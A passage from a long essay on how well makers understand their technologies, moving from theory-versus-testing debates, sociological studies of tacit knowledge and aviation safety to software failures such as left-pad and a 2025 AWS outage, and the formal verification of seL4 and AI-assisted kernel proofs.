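By contrast, Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, holds in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that reliable technology typically grows out of theoretical understanding and that modern AI "departs sharply" from this pattern. His examples of the normal pattern include semiconductors and spaceflight.

The transistor fits this description fairly well. In 1945 William Shockley of Bell Labs used the quantum theory of solids to design an amplifier in which an electric field would change how well a piece of semiconductor conducted. It failed, and his colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. While investigating this in December 1947, Bardeen and Walter Brattain made an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had planned. Shockley then designed another kind, the junction transistor,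 on paper, and Bell Labs had one working about two years later. They would hardly have known what to look for without the theory, but they also needed a failed device and some luck.

Nuclear weapons are an even clearer case. The discovery of fission in 1938 surprised the chemists who made it, but physicists explained it within weeks. In 1940, before anyone had separated enough uranium-235 to see, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that about 600 grams of it could sustain an explosive chain reaction. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, but they were right that a bomb was possible. Later measurements corrected the estimate, and the designers were so sure of the uranium bomb that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test. They did test the plutonium bomb before using it, because its mechanism was much harder to get right.

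Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* mostly sides with LeCun, but offers satellite navigation as a case in which theory came first. Without general relativity, it says, a phone's position would drift by about 7 miles a day. Engineers tested the theory's prediction in 1977 by launching a satellite clock with its correction switched off. The clock was predicted to run fast by 446.5 parts in a trillion, and they measured 442.5. Without the theory, they could still have measured and removed the error, but they would have had no reason to expect it.

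Spaceflight is a less suitable example for Nguyen than it first appears, because a single machine can rely on theory for some things and on testing for others. Newton's laws let engineers calculate the Saturn V's route to the Moon before anyone had made the trip, but the rocket also depended on injectors they had found through 2,000 tests.

### Who chooses the examples

LeCun, defending neural networks against a charge of alchemy, listed inventions that came before the theories that explain them. Nguyen, who wants AI to become a mature science, listed technologies that came after their theories. Neither counted how often each order occurs, so LeCun's "almost always" and Nguyen's "typically" are guesses.

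Two American studies in the 1960s tried to measure how much new technology depended on basic research, and they reached very different answers. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight traced 20 weapons systems back to about 700 research events and classed only 0.3% of them as basic research with no practical aim. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then sponsored a study called TRACES. It followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, much further back and classed 70% of the key events as research with no practical mission. Each sponsor got a result that suited it, mainly because the studies chose different inventions and starting dates.

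Lists of inventions that worked without a theory leave out the ones that failed. Alchemists never made gold, and inventors spent centuries on perpetual motion machines because they didn't know the thermodynamics that rules them out. Windows on Theory compares cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. For about three centuries, many people thought the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount taken from a keyword, was unbreakable. In 1863 Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it. The cipher's long record of apparent success proved little about its security, because a cleverer opponent could still try something new.

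### Three kinds of ignorance

The statement that nobody understood a machine can mean at least three things. The makers may lack a *deep theory*, one that derives the machine's behaviour from general principles. They may lack a *record of know-how*, so that a new team could not make the thing again. Or they may lack *reliable prediction*, the ability to say beforehand how it will perform. The cases combine these in different ways:

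| Case | Deep theory | Record of know-how | Reliable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines in the 1770s | No | Yes | Yes, for familiar designs |
| F-1 engine in 1966 | Partial | Yes | Yes, for the tested design |
| Fogbank when production restarted | Secret | Incomplete | No |
| General anaesthesia today | Partial | Yes | Mostly, with monitoring |
| Uranium bomb in 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes, without a full test |

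Engineers without a deep theory could often predict what their machines would do. Watt could not have derived Carnot's limit, but he understood a good deal about his engine if understanding means being able to predict the effects of changes and trace failures to their causes.

Predictions based only on testing are most reliable near the conditions of the tests. Engineers ran the F-1's final injector at thrusts from about a fifth below normal to a fifth above and could trust it within that range, but a new injector needed new tests. The NNSA's staff unknowingly went beyond the tested conditions when they cleaned up an old process. A good theory applies much further from the conditions in which it was tested. Nguyen's example is the law of gravity, which holds both on the ground and for the Moon's orbit.

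Nguyen points to scaling laws as a way to predict how well a neural network will perform. These formulas, fitted to past training runs, estimate a network's final error from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. They have held over many orders of magnitude, so developers can forecast that error before paying for a large run. But no comparable method predicts which questions the finished network will get wrong.

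Nguyen therefore argues that testing in AI "substitutes" for understanding, whereas in aeronautics it is backed by theory. He adds that AI developers improve their systems against the same scores they use to judge them, a practice with "no clear analogue" in many other fields. The Cornish engineers who competed on duty and the Rocketdyne engineers who worked towards 45 milliseconds seem to have done something fairly similar, although they chose each change to their engines themselves, while an algorithm adjusts a network's weights. A pumping engine also does one job under conditions that hardly vary. People can ask a chatbot almost anything, so even a very large set of tests covers a much smaller share of what it will have to do.

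## Field studies of scientists and engineers at work

Historical records mostly contain what engineers chose to write down, so some researchers have studied daily work in laboratories and control rooms by watching people, interviewing them or reading their private papers. These researchers come closest to saying that technology is messy inside and only looks simple from a distance, though each argues for a different part of that claim.

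### Certainty at a distance

Ludwik Fleck, a physician who ran medical laboratories in Lwów (then part of Poland), made an early version of the argument in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935). He described how a finding changes as it moves away from the specialists who made it. They report it cautiously in journals. Handbooks select findings from the journals and fit them together, and popular accounts drop the remaining doubts and disputes, so the public receives something simple, vivid and certain. Fleck thought specialists were affected too, because they took their ideal of knowledge from these popular accounts.

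Ludwik Fleck's main example was the Wassermann test for syphilis, introduced in 1906. August Wassermann and his colleagues mixed a patient's blood serum with an extract of syphilitic tissue, expecting to detect antibodies to the microbe. At first the test picked up only 15 to 20% of known cases. Laboratory workers adjusted the quantities and procedures until it picked up 70 to 90%, but they also found that extracts of healthy organs worked, which the original explanation did not allow for. A doctor who sent off a blood sample saw only a positive or negative result.

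Fleck knew the laboratory side of the test from his own work with it. He did not measure what doctors or patients believed about it, so his account of the public's certainty describes texts more than their readers.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) asked how scientists learn to build a device that others have already built. The device was the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory first ran in 1968 and announced in 1970. Earlier gas lasers had not worked above about half of atmospheric pressure, because the current tended to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadian laboratory sent the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

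In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or taken in someone who had worked there. Two attempts to learn from people who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

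Secrecy was partly to blame. One scientist told Collins that a published article always showed that its authors had built the device but never gave enough detail for anyone else to build it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

But the builders also didn't know which details mattered. One design needed a pair of curved electrodes, and the laboratory that supplied the equations for the curve gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the shape impossible to make. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. In another case, success depended on an electrical property of a transformer that builders had thought insignificant. One of the developers had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked.

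These scientists relied on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people cannot fully put into words. Fogbank's makers had a similar problem when their written process left out an impurity that nobody had known was essential. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) reports that Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how long a piece of sapphire keeps vibrating, partly because they lacked the Russians' unwritten technique.

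Collins admitted that the laser probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and the work was experimental. Written instructions were also improving. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though one American laboratory still began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances. By then, firms had begun selling finished lasers, which customers could use without acquiring the builders' skill or hearing about the four theories.

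### Who doubts and who doesn't

The French sociologist Bruno Latour called this disappearance of the work behind a successful product *blackboxing*. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he explained that once a machine runs well, people attend only to what goes in and what comes out, so the more successful a technology is, the more opaque it becomes. His example was an overhead projector, which people barely notice during a lecture. When it breaks down, repairers open it and see a collection of parts, each with its own job.

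Parnas's programmers hid details deliberately, but in Latour's account details can go unseen without anyone hiding them, because people stop looking at things that give them no trouble. Opacity is therefore a poor sign of ignorance. Repairers can usually open the projector in Latour's example and understand it, and the lecturer using it was right to expect it to work.

Donald MacKenzie based *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, largely on interviews with the people who developed the guidance systems. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California to a Pacific atoll, but in a nuclear war they would have flown north, along routes that no test had covered. Downer notes in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that engineers who took part in the tests privately doubted how much the results showed about performance in a real war.

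MacKenzie drew the pattern as a curve, which he called the *certainty trough*. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people who produce the knowledge. It is lowest among people who are committed to the programme but did not produce the knowledge themselves, such as officials who rely on its accuracy figures. It is highest among people who are hostile to the programme or prefer a rival technology, such as supporters of bombers.

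This conflicts with Fleck's view that certainty keeps growing as knowledge spreads outward. If MacKenzie is right, distant critics may doubt a technology more than its makers do, and its managers and loyal customers are the most likely to be overconfident. But MacKenzie sketched the trough rather than plotting it from measurements. Myanna Lahsen, who spent several years among climate modellers, argued in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that the trough did not fit them well. Building something can make people attached to it as well as aware of its weaknesses, and some modellers seemed less alert to their own models' faults than colleagues who worked with weather observations.

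### Brian Wynne's "Unruly Technology"

Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, made the argument most broadly in his 1988 article "Unruly Technology". He held that the people running a technical system constantly have to decide what its rules mean and what to do where they don't apply, while outsiders imagine that the system obeys rules its designers have laid down. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) quotes the central passage, where Wynne writes that "beneath a public image of rule-following behavior" experts face far more ambiguity and have to make uncertain judgments.

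Wynne was describing systems that were working normally. Written rules have to cover many sites and years, so they cannot anticipate every worn valve or awkward shift. Staff work around these problems, and their solutions become habits. Stilgoe, in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, sums up the view by saying that technology generates new rules as well as following old ones.

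Such habits may be sensible where they arise but dangerous in combination. In an earlier paper, *Technology as Cultural Process*, Wynne (1983) proposed thinking of a technology as several local cultures, each perhaps essential, that may communicate and coordinate badly. Designers may then rely on a condition that operators have stopped maintaining, without either group knowing about the mismatch.

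An explosion at Abbeystead in Lancashire in May 1984 fits this description closely. A water authority had invited local residents to see a new scheme that pumped water through a tunnel from one river to another. The designers had meant the tunnel to stay full, but operators had been leaving a drain valve partly open. While the pumps stood idle for 17 days, some of the water ran out, and methane from the surrounding rock collected in the empty space. When the staff started the pumps for the visitors, the rising water pushed the gas into the room where they were standing. Something ignited it, and 16 people died.

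The operators did not know that a full tunnel kept gas out, and the designers had not expected dangerous amounts of methane. Each group understood the scheme well enough to do its work, and until that evening nothing had happened to show that their understandings were incompatible.

After an accident, investigators compare what people did with the manual and find departures from it. Wynne's argument implies that they would have found some on an ordinary day too. The public, which imagined that workers strictly followed the rules, may then mistake normal practice for a scandal. In many control rooms, for example, tags hang over lights without anyone noticing. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a tag hanging from a switch hid a warning light that might have told operators that two valves were shut.

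Officials can also blame the person at the controls, which Wynne discussed as "user error". Stilgoe takes up this point through the case of Joshua Brown, who died in Florida in May 2016 when his Tesla, driving in Autopilot mode, failed to detect a white truck crossing the road. After the crash, Tesla said in a statement that Autopilot was in a "public beta phase", meaning it was still being tested. Stilgoe considers "self-driving" and "autonomous" misleading names for such cars. A name like Autopilot gives drivers a simple idea of what a car can do, and in this case that idea overstated the car's abilities, though nobody can now establish what Brown believed about the system.

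Wynne's best evidence that a simple public account can mislead people comes from a later study, *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, of how sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, dealt with scientific advice after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Rain had brought radioactive caesium down on the hills. The government banned the sale of affected sheep and said the ban would last about three weeks, because scientists expected the caesium to become locked in the soil. They based this on clay soils, but in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, the grass kept taking up caesium, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

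The farmers knew things that the scientists did not. When researchers fenced sheep into small plots to test a soil treatment, farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition if confined, and the researchers later abandoned the experiment. The scientists' confident forecast gave people a false belief about something that mattered to them, so it is a much clearer case of an illusion than a microwave oven's control panel.

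Wynne's general claim is harder to assess. He wrote that "all good ethnographic research" on working technical systems finds the same ambiguity behind the rules. If someone reported a plant where the staff followed the manual closely, a defender could reply that the research wasn't good enough. It is also unclear how far the public imagines perfect obedience to rules, since most people have had a job and know from experience that the work differs from the manual.

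### Why nobody can test a jetliner enough

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, applied similar ideas to aircraft, which seem to be evidence against those ideas because aircraft so rarely fail. *Anatomy of a Disaster* begins with one of the rare failures. In April 1988, an 18-foot length of cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots managed to land.

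Boeing had designed the aircraft's metal skin to prevent this. Straps divided it into panels ten inches across, to stop a tear from spreading, and the design allowed for tears up to 40 inches long. When engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, the skin flapped open safely. They had also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as often as they expected in an aircraft's lifetime, without producing any major cracks.

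The test fuselage, however, was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had spent its life in warm, salty air and came from an early batch with poorly glued joints. Salt water seeped between the metal sheets and corroded them. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivets, then suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, one caused by a belief that engineers had good reasons to hold but that turned out to be false. He argues that such accidents are unavoidable, since every test leaves out some features of the real world and engineers have to judge which ones matter. This seems right in general, but Aloha is a debatable example. The official investigation blamed the airline's maintenance. In 1987, Boeing had also recommended inspecting all joints of this kind, but the US Federal Aviation Administration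 (FAA) required inspections of only some. Engineers already knew the joints were weak, although the suddenness of the failure surprised them.

The general problem is arithmetical. *The Aviation Paradox* explains that the FAA expects an aircraft's critical systems to run for an average of a billion hours between failures. To demonstrate this directly, a single system would have to run without failing for more than 114,000 years. Engineers therefore test the parts separately and combine the results. If a system has two identical units and needs only one of them, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, the chance that both fail is

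0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or 1 in 100 million. But this holds only if the failures are independent. Birds fly in flocks, so whatever puts a bird into one engine may well put another into the second. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that such ambiguities make calculations of this kind imperfect guides to what backup systems achieve in practice.

Tests of single parts are also open to doubt. To find out whether an engine can survive a bird strike, engineers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds, because thawed ones have lost moisture. After decades of such tests, experts still disagree about what kind of bird to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

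This evidence suggests that the FAA's figures should be unreliable, yet jetliners are about as reliable as the FAA predicts. Downer argues that the regulator does not really depend on the tests, even though its paperwork suggests it does. A new jetliner is so similar to earlier ones that their service record is a good guide to how it will perform. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and let air forces try new ideas first. Composite materials and electronic flight controls were both used in military aircraft for decades before airliners depended on them. When an airliner does crash, investigators study the causes thoroughly, and what they learn remains useful because the designs stay similar.

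Concorde broke with this tradition in its shape, speed, materials and cruising height. It had one fatal crash, in 2000. Downer estimates that it made about 50,000 flights and concludes that it was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jetliners. One crash is weak evidence for that conclusion, because an aircraft that crashes once in a million flights would still have about a 5% chance of crashing at least once in 50,000. The record suggests that Concorde was more dangerous than ordinary jetliners, but it made too few flights before its airlines retired it in 2003 for anyone to be sure by how much.

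Nuclear reactors are a more important contrast to jetliners. There were only about 400 in 2011, of several basic types, and even reactors of the same type differ because builders adapt them to their sites. Regulators therefore have to rely on tests and calculations without enough experience to check them against, as aviation regulators can. Downer thinks that engineers' ability to build safe jetliners doesn't show they can build equally safe reactors.

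A long service record cannot guarantee that a factory follows its own procedures. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* discusses a January 2024 incident in which a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel for a repair and left out the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing could not produce a record of the removal. The limits of engineering knowledge did not cause this gap between rules and practice.

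### What the critics say

In "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993), the political theorist Langdon Winner attacked much of this research, including work by Collins, Latour and MacKenzie. He complained that these researchers explained how technologies come about but showed little interest in how they then affect people. In his view, they studied the groups that had a say in a design but overlooked those that had none, neglected deeper economic and cultural forces, and avoided judging whether a technology was good or bad. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, similarly note that the wider political setting plays only a minor part in one of the school's founding works.

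Winner thought the messiness of laboratories was the wrong thing to look for, though he did not deny it. Borgmann similarly worried less about what people believe about central heating than about how it changes their lives. Winner's criticism applies less to Wynne, who wrote about farmers with no say in the science that governed them. But it does show that the claim that simplicity is an illusion leaves out who gains from the simple picture. Tesla had a commercial reason to prefer the name Autopilot, while nobody profited from the doctor's ignorance of how the Wassermann test had developed.

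In 2002 Collins criticised his own school. He and Robert Evans objected that sociologists had shown experts to be less certain than they seemed, but in doing so had blurred the line between experts and everyone else. They argued that the Cumbrian farmers deserved a hearing because they knew about sheep and hill grazing, and that this did not give the general public the same kind of authority.

Another worry is that these researchers chose cases where something had gone wrong. Collins picked a laser that few people could build, and accidents attract investigators who look for irregularities. In *Disaster, Asymmetries and Interferences*, a study of the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, Law recommends treating success and failure alike. Otherwise, a shortcut looks like a cause after a crash, even though it may have helped thousands of trains run on time.

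In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, observed aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which handle dangerous work with few accidents. They found that when a carrier's flight deck got busy, authority often passed from the senior officer to whoever knew most about the problem. This informal practice does not appear on an organisation chart, but it seems to help keep the crews safe. Wynne's observation therefore also holds in places that work well, though there the departures from the rules look more like skill than disorder.

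Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox PARC, came to a similar conclusion about photocopier technicians in *Talking About Machines* (1996). The company gave them manuals with step-by-step instructions for finding faults. When the instructions failed, technicians diagnosed the problem by telling one another stories about odd machines they had seen. Someone who compared their behaviour only with the official procedure would have recorded a series of violations. But the technicians understood the copiers better than the manuals conveyed, and Xerox later built a database of their tips.

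Engineers have also objected that philosophical doubts about testing rarely matter in practice. Downer quotes the historian Edward Constant's remark that "most of our stuff works most of the time", and grants its force. An engineer who wants a better phone can tolerate some uncertainty. The doubts become serious only when a single failure could be catastrophic and the makers claim to know that such a failure will almost never happen.

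### Illusion or simplification

All these studies found that technical work was less orderly than its official description, but few of the researchers measured whether the description misled outsiders. The Cumbrian ban is the best documented exception, because the forecast was public, specific and wrong.

Jetliners are harder to classify. Passengers are right to believe that a modern airliner is extremely unlikely to crash, and they can rely on that belief without knowing about rivets or bird cannons. But if Downer is right about how regulators judge new designs, passengers who also believe that engineers proved this by testing the aircraft before it entered service are wrong. This second belief does no harm on board, but it could do a good deal of harm if a politician held it while deciding how far to trust the same kind of calculation for a new type of reactor.

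## What software failures and proofs show about programmers' understanding

Sociologists had to go into laboratories to see how technical work is done. Software is easier to study from outside because anyone can read the code of many important programs, and some companies publish detailed accounts of their worst failures.

### How much code there is

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs every Android phone and most web servers, had about 10,000 lines of code when Linus Torvalds released it in 1991. It had about 176,000 at version 1.0 in 1994 and passed 40 million in January 2025. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need nearly four years to finish, and other programmers would have changed much of the code by then.

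The kernel's size is a poor measure of how hard it is to understand, however. More than half of it is drivers, which operate particular devices, and any one computer uses only a few of them. In 2020 the driver for AMD's graphics chips made up about a tenth of the kernel, and much of that was lists of hardware settings generated by a program. A file in the source code names the people responsible for each part, so a programmer with a question about a network card can find someone who knows network cards. Most of the kernel's 40 million lines have someone who understands them, though probably no one person understands them all.

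Size causes more trouble when it comes from old decisions that nobody dares to reverse. James Hague, who designs video games, collected examples in a 2012 essay, *We Who Value Simplicity Have Built Incomprehensible Machines*. The Unix command for listing files has more than 35 options, and one version of its manual describes the relationships between them as "quite complex". Intel processors still have an instruction for a kind of decimal arithmetic that seemed useful in the 1970s. Hague concludes that such choices piled up until programmers accepted systems that were "impossible to understand". His examples show why a newcomer has so much to learn, but they don't show that the systems are impossible to understand, since he explains each example in a few sentences.

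Most applications also contain a lot of code that their programmers did not write. The security firm Black Duck examined 965 commercial codebases in 2024 and found an average of about 900 open-source components in each application. Nearly two-thirds were included because another component needed them. These figures may not be typical, since companies often order such audits when they are buying another firm. But a 2019 study of JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, similarly found that installing an average package (a shared component) meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 people who maintained them.

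### Eleven lines of JavaScript

JavaScript programmers share packages through a registry run by a company called npm. One package, left-pad, adds spaces or zeros to the left of a piece of text, so that 7 can become 007. It was 11 lines long, according to Slashdot's *How One Dev Broke Node and Thousands of Projects* (2016). In March 2016 it disappeared, and npm described what happened:

1. Azer Koçulu, the author of left-pad, also had a package called kik. The messaging company Kik wanted that name, and npm decided that the company should have it.
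2. On 22 March Koçulu removed kik and 272 other packages, including left-pad, without warning the people who used them.
3. Shortly after 2:30 in the afternoon, Pacific time, npm began to see hundreds of failures a minute as other projects requested left-pad and could not get it.
4. Within ten minutes another programmer, Cameron Westland, published a replacement that did the same job. But it was numbered 1.0.0, and a package called line-numbers asked for exactly version 0.0.3. Widely used tools such as Babel depended on line-numbers, so they kept failing.
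5. npm did not normally let anyone restore a removed version. It made an exception, found the original in a backup and had it back by 4:55.

Any JavaScript programmer could have understood left-pad in a few minutes, but most of the people whose projects failed did not know they were using it. They included programmers at Kik, the company in the dispute. *I've liberated my modules* (2016), an online discussion of the affair, quotes Kik's head of messenger, who wrote that a code-checking tool had relied on left-pad "through a long chain of dependencies" and that the team was confused.

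That kind of ignorance is easy to fix, because every package lists the others it needs and a programmer can print out the whole chain in seconds. Few people had a reason to look while everything worked, much as Latour's lecturer had no reason to think about the projector. Even if they had looked, the list would not have shown them that left-pad's author could remove it so suddenly. npm soon made it harder to remove a package that others depend on.

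### How Amazon lost an address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, storage and databases to other companies. Its data centres in Northern Virginia began to fail just before midnight, Pacific time, on 19 October 2025, and did not fully recover until the next afternoon. heise's *AWS Outage* reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. AWS's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, is detailed enough to follow step by step.

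The trouble started in DynamoDB, a database service. Other programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Those machines change all the time, so AWS updates the directory automatically. A program called the Planner writes plans, which list the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Each copy runs independently in a separate group of data centres, so updates can continue if one fails.

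That night the programs acted in an unlucky order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, which it was, and started to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor began its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
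4. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had made its check at the start and did not repeat it.
5. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use. DynamoDB's entry in the directory became empty, and the system was left in a state that no Enactor could repair.

Programmers call this a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when separate processes happen to act in a particular order. Engineers traced the problem to the directory within 50 minutes and restored the missing information by 2:25 a.m.

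By then the first fault had caused another in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A management program checks every physical server every few minutes to renew what AWS calls a lease, and a server without a lease cannot take on new virtual computers. These checks need DynamoDB, so leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and it had to queue them again. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. After trying several remedies, the engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

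A backlog then delayed the network settings for new virtual computers. A program that tests whether machines are healthy treated some that had not received their settings as faulty and took working equipment out of service. The last problems in AWS's main timeline ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after the directory entry went blank.

A fair test of makers' understanding, suggested earlier, is whether they can find out why something failed and predict what a change will do. AWS's engineers did well at explaining the failure. They identified the faulty check and showed how one failure led to the next, though they did not explain in their account why the first Enactor was so slow. They did much worse at prediction, since nobody had noticed that the check could go out of date and they had no plan for restoring so many leases at once. Afterwards AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors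 worldwide until it could fix the fault.

The three Enactors were supposed to make the system safer, like the duplicate units in Downer's aircraft calculations. They ran independently but changed the same directory entry, so one could undo another's work.

### What engineers think is happening

Company reports mostly describe machines and contain less about what engineers believed during a failure. Experts studied those beliefs directly at a workshop in March 2017, and the findings appeared in the *STELLA Report from the SNAFUcatchers Workshop on Coping With Complexity* (2017). According to *STELLA* (2020), a later summary, about 20 experts from different companies brought incidents from their own workplaces and analysed them together, using postmortems, the reviews that engineers write after a failure.

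Engineers cannot watch a large system directly. They see graphs, logs and the results of commands, and they work from a mental model of the system behind them. The workshop found that these models differed because people had worked on different parts, and that they went out of date as colleagues changed things. Even experienced engineers were surprised by how their own systems behaved. Some of the faults had been present for weeks or months before a minor event triggered them. The report called such hidden weaknesses "dark debt", a term that would also fit AWS's out-of-date check. Unlike ordinary technical debt, which is a shortcut that programmers may know they have taken, dark debt is invisible until it causes a failure.

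David Woods, the safety researcher who edited the report, had argued since the 1980s that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one person's model of it falls rapidly. The report calls this "Woods' Theorem", but it is an unproven observation, and the workshop did not measure how accurate anyone's model was. It also applies only to individuals. In the incidents, engineers often found the fault by combining their different partial models, so the group could know enough even when no member did. The participants had chosen incidents worth discussing, which probably made surprises look more common than they are in ordinary work.

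Machine learning systems can also surprise the engineers who build them. In 2015 D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described a principle they called "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from its floor area and number of rooms. Larger flats tend to have more rooms, so training divides the weight between the two inputs. If an engineer removes the number of rooms and retrains the model, floor area will get a larger weight, even though its data hasn't changed. In a product with hundreds of inputs, changing one can alter the weights of all the others.

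Parnas wanted each likely change to affect only one module, which is hard to achieve here. Sculley's group also warned that other teams may start using a model's predictions without telling its owners, who may then break those teams' products by improving their own. Much of the difficulty lay in ordinary code, though. The group estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning, with the rest mainly moving data in and out. Their paper lists lessons from experience and does not measure how often these problems occur.

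### A kernel with a proof

The best evidence that programmers can understand what they run comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported a mathematical proof, with every step checked by a computer, that the kernel's code does what its specification requires in every situation the specification covers.

The specification defines what each request to the kernel should do, but not how. Klein and colleagues then had to show that the kernel's C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. Suppose the specification and the kernel are in matching states. Whenever the code can move the kernel to a new state, the specification must allow a move to a state that matches it. If this holds for every possible step, and the two start in matching states, they will match for as long as the kernel runs.

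The proof had two stages. The first connected the original specification to a more detailed one, and the second connected that to the code. Most of the work in the first stage went into *invariants*, facts that must remain true whatever the kernel does. For example, if one item in a list points forward to a second, the second must point back to the first. The team proved more than 150 of these. Together, the results imply that the kernel will never crash or get stuck in an endless loop, even if the programs running on it are malicious.

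These guarantees depend on assumptions. The 2009 proof assumed that the processor and the program that translates C into machine instructions both worked correctly. It also left out 600 lines of low-level code and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The team has since removed the need to trust the translation on some processors. seL4's current list, *What the Proofs Assume*, still includes correct hardware and well-behaved devices. The proof that secrets cannot leak does not cover someone who infers them from how long an operation takes.

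Even so, the list answers an earlier objection to abstraction, that makers can't state its limits because they don't know them all. seL4's makers can state nearly all of them, at least for the properties they have proved. They cannot prove that they specified the right thing. Klein and colleagues imagine a cynic who says the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They accept the point, but reply that the specification is a third as long as the code and uses simpler ideas, so people are more likely to spot a mistake in it.

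The project also showed that careful programmers can miss many mistakes. Tests and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the main proof began, and the proof found another 144, or about one for every 60 lines. Most were simple, such as typos or missing updates after the specification changed, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. The programmers were experts working from an exact specification, so ordinary software probably contains plenty of similar mistakes.

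Finding them this way took a lot of work. Writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years and proving it took about 20, though nine of those went into tools and methods that other projects could use. The proof for the 8,700 lines of C was 200,000 lines long. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* estimates that it would fill 3,500 printed pages, and by 2015 the proof files had grown to about 500,000 lines.

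Changes could also take a long time to verify. One small new feature took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another, which broke assumptions throughout the kernel, took about a person-year to verify, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). That paper also cites evidence that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so doubling the statement makes the proof about four times as long. This helps explain why nobody has verified all of Linux.

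### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that, for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and that perhaps a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. Kleppmann expected AI to change this, and it did in 2026.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for proofs one step at a time. A language model suggests several next steps, and the proof checker tests them. Other tools repair some of the faulty suggestions and discard any that lead to a statement with a counterexample. The system then continues from the most promising position. It proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set from seL4, where an earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8%. Experts working with it needed on average 79.8% less effort to write proofs.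 But people had already decided what to prove, which was a large part of the original work.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project that started from nothing. A team used Anthropic's Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small kernel that universities use for teaching:

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of kernel code | 8,700 of C, plus 600 of assembly | 6,657 of C and assembly |
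| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| Lines of proof per line of kernel | about 22 | about 240 |
| Time spent on the proof | about 20 person-years | 102 days |

Even ten people working every one of those 102 days would have spent less than three person-years. The two kernels and their proofs differ, so the exact saving in labor is uncertain, but it is clearly large. People still did much of the thinking. They planned the proof in detail and helped design its intermediate layers, and their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as the paper.

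Probably no one will ever read all 1.6 million lines of the proof, and no one has to. A proof checker goes through them, so people need to trust only the checker, the model of the hardware and the statement of what the kernel should do. They can trust the result even if no one understands the proof. Someone who trusts the theorem for this reason knows that the kernel works but may not know why, which matters if they later want to redesign it.

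### When the programmer becomes a user

AI also writes ordinary code, usually without a proof that it is correct. A programmer can now describe a program to an AI and run the result without learning how it works, much like someone using a microwave oven.

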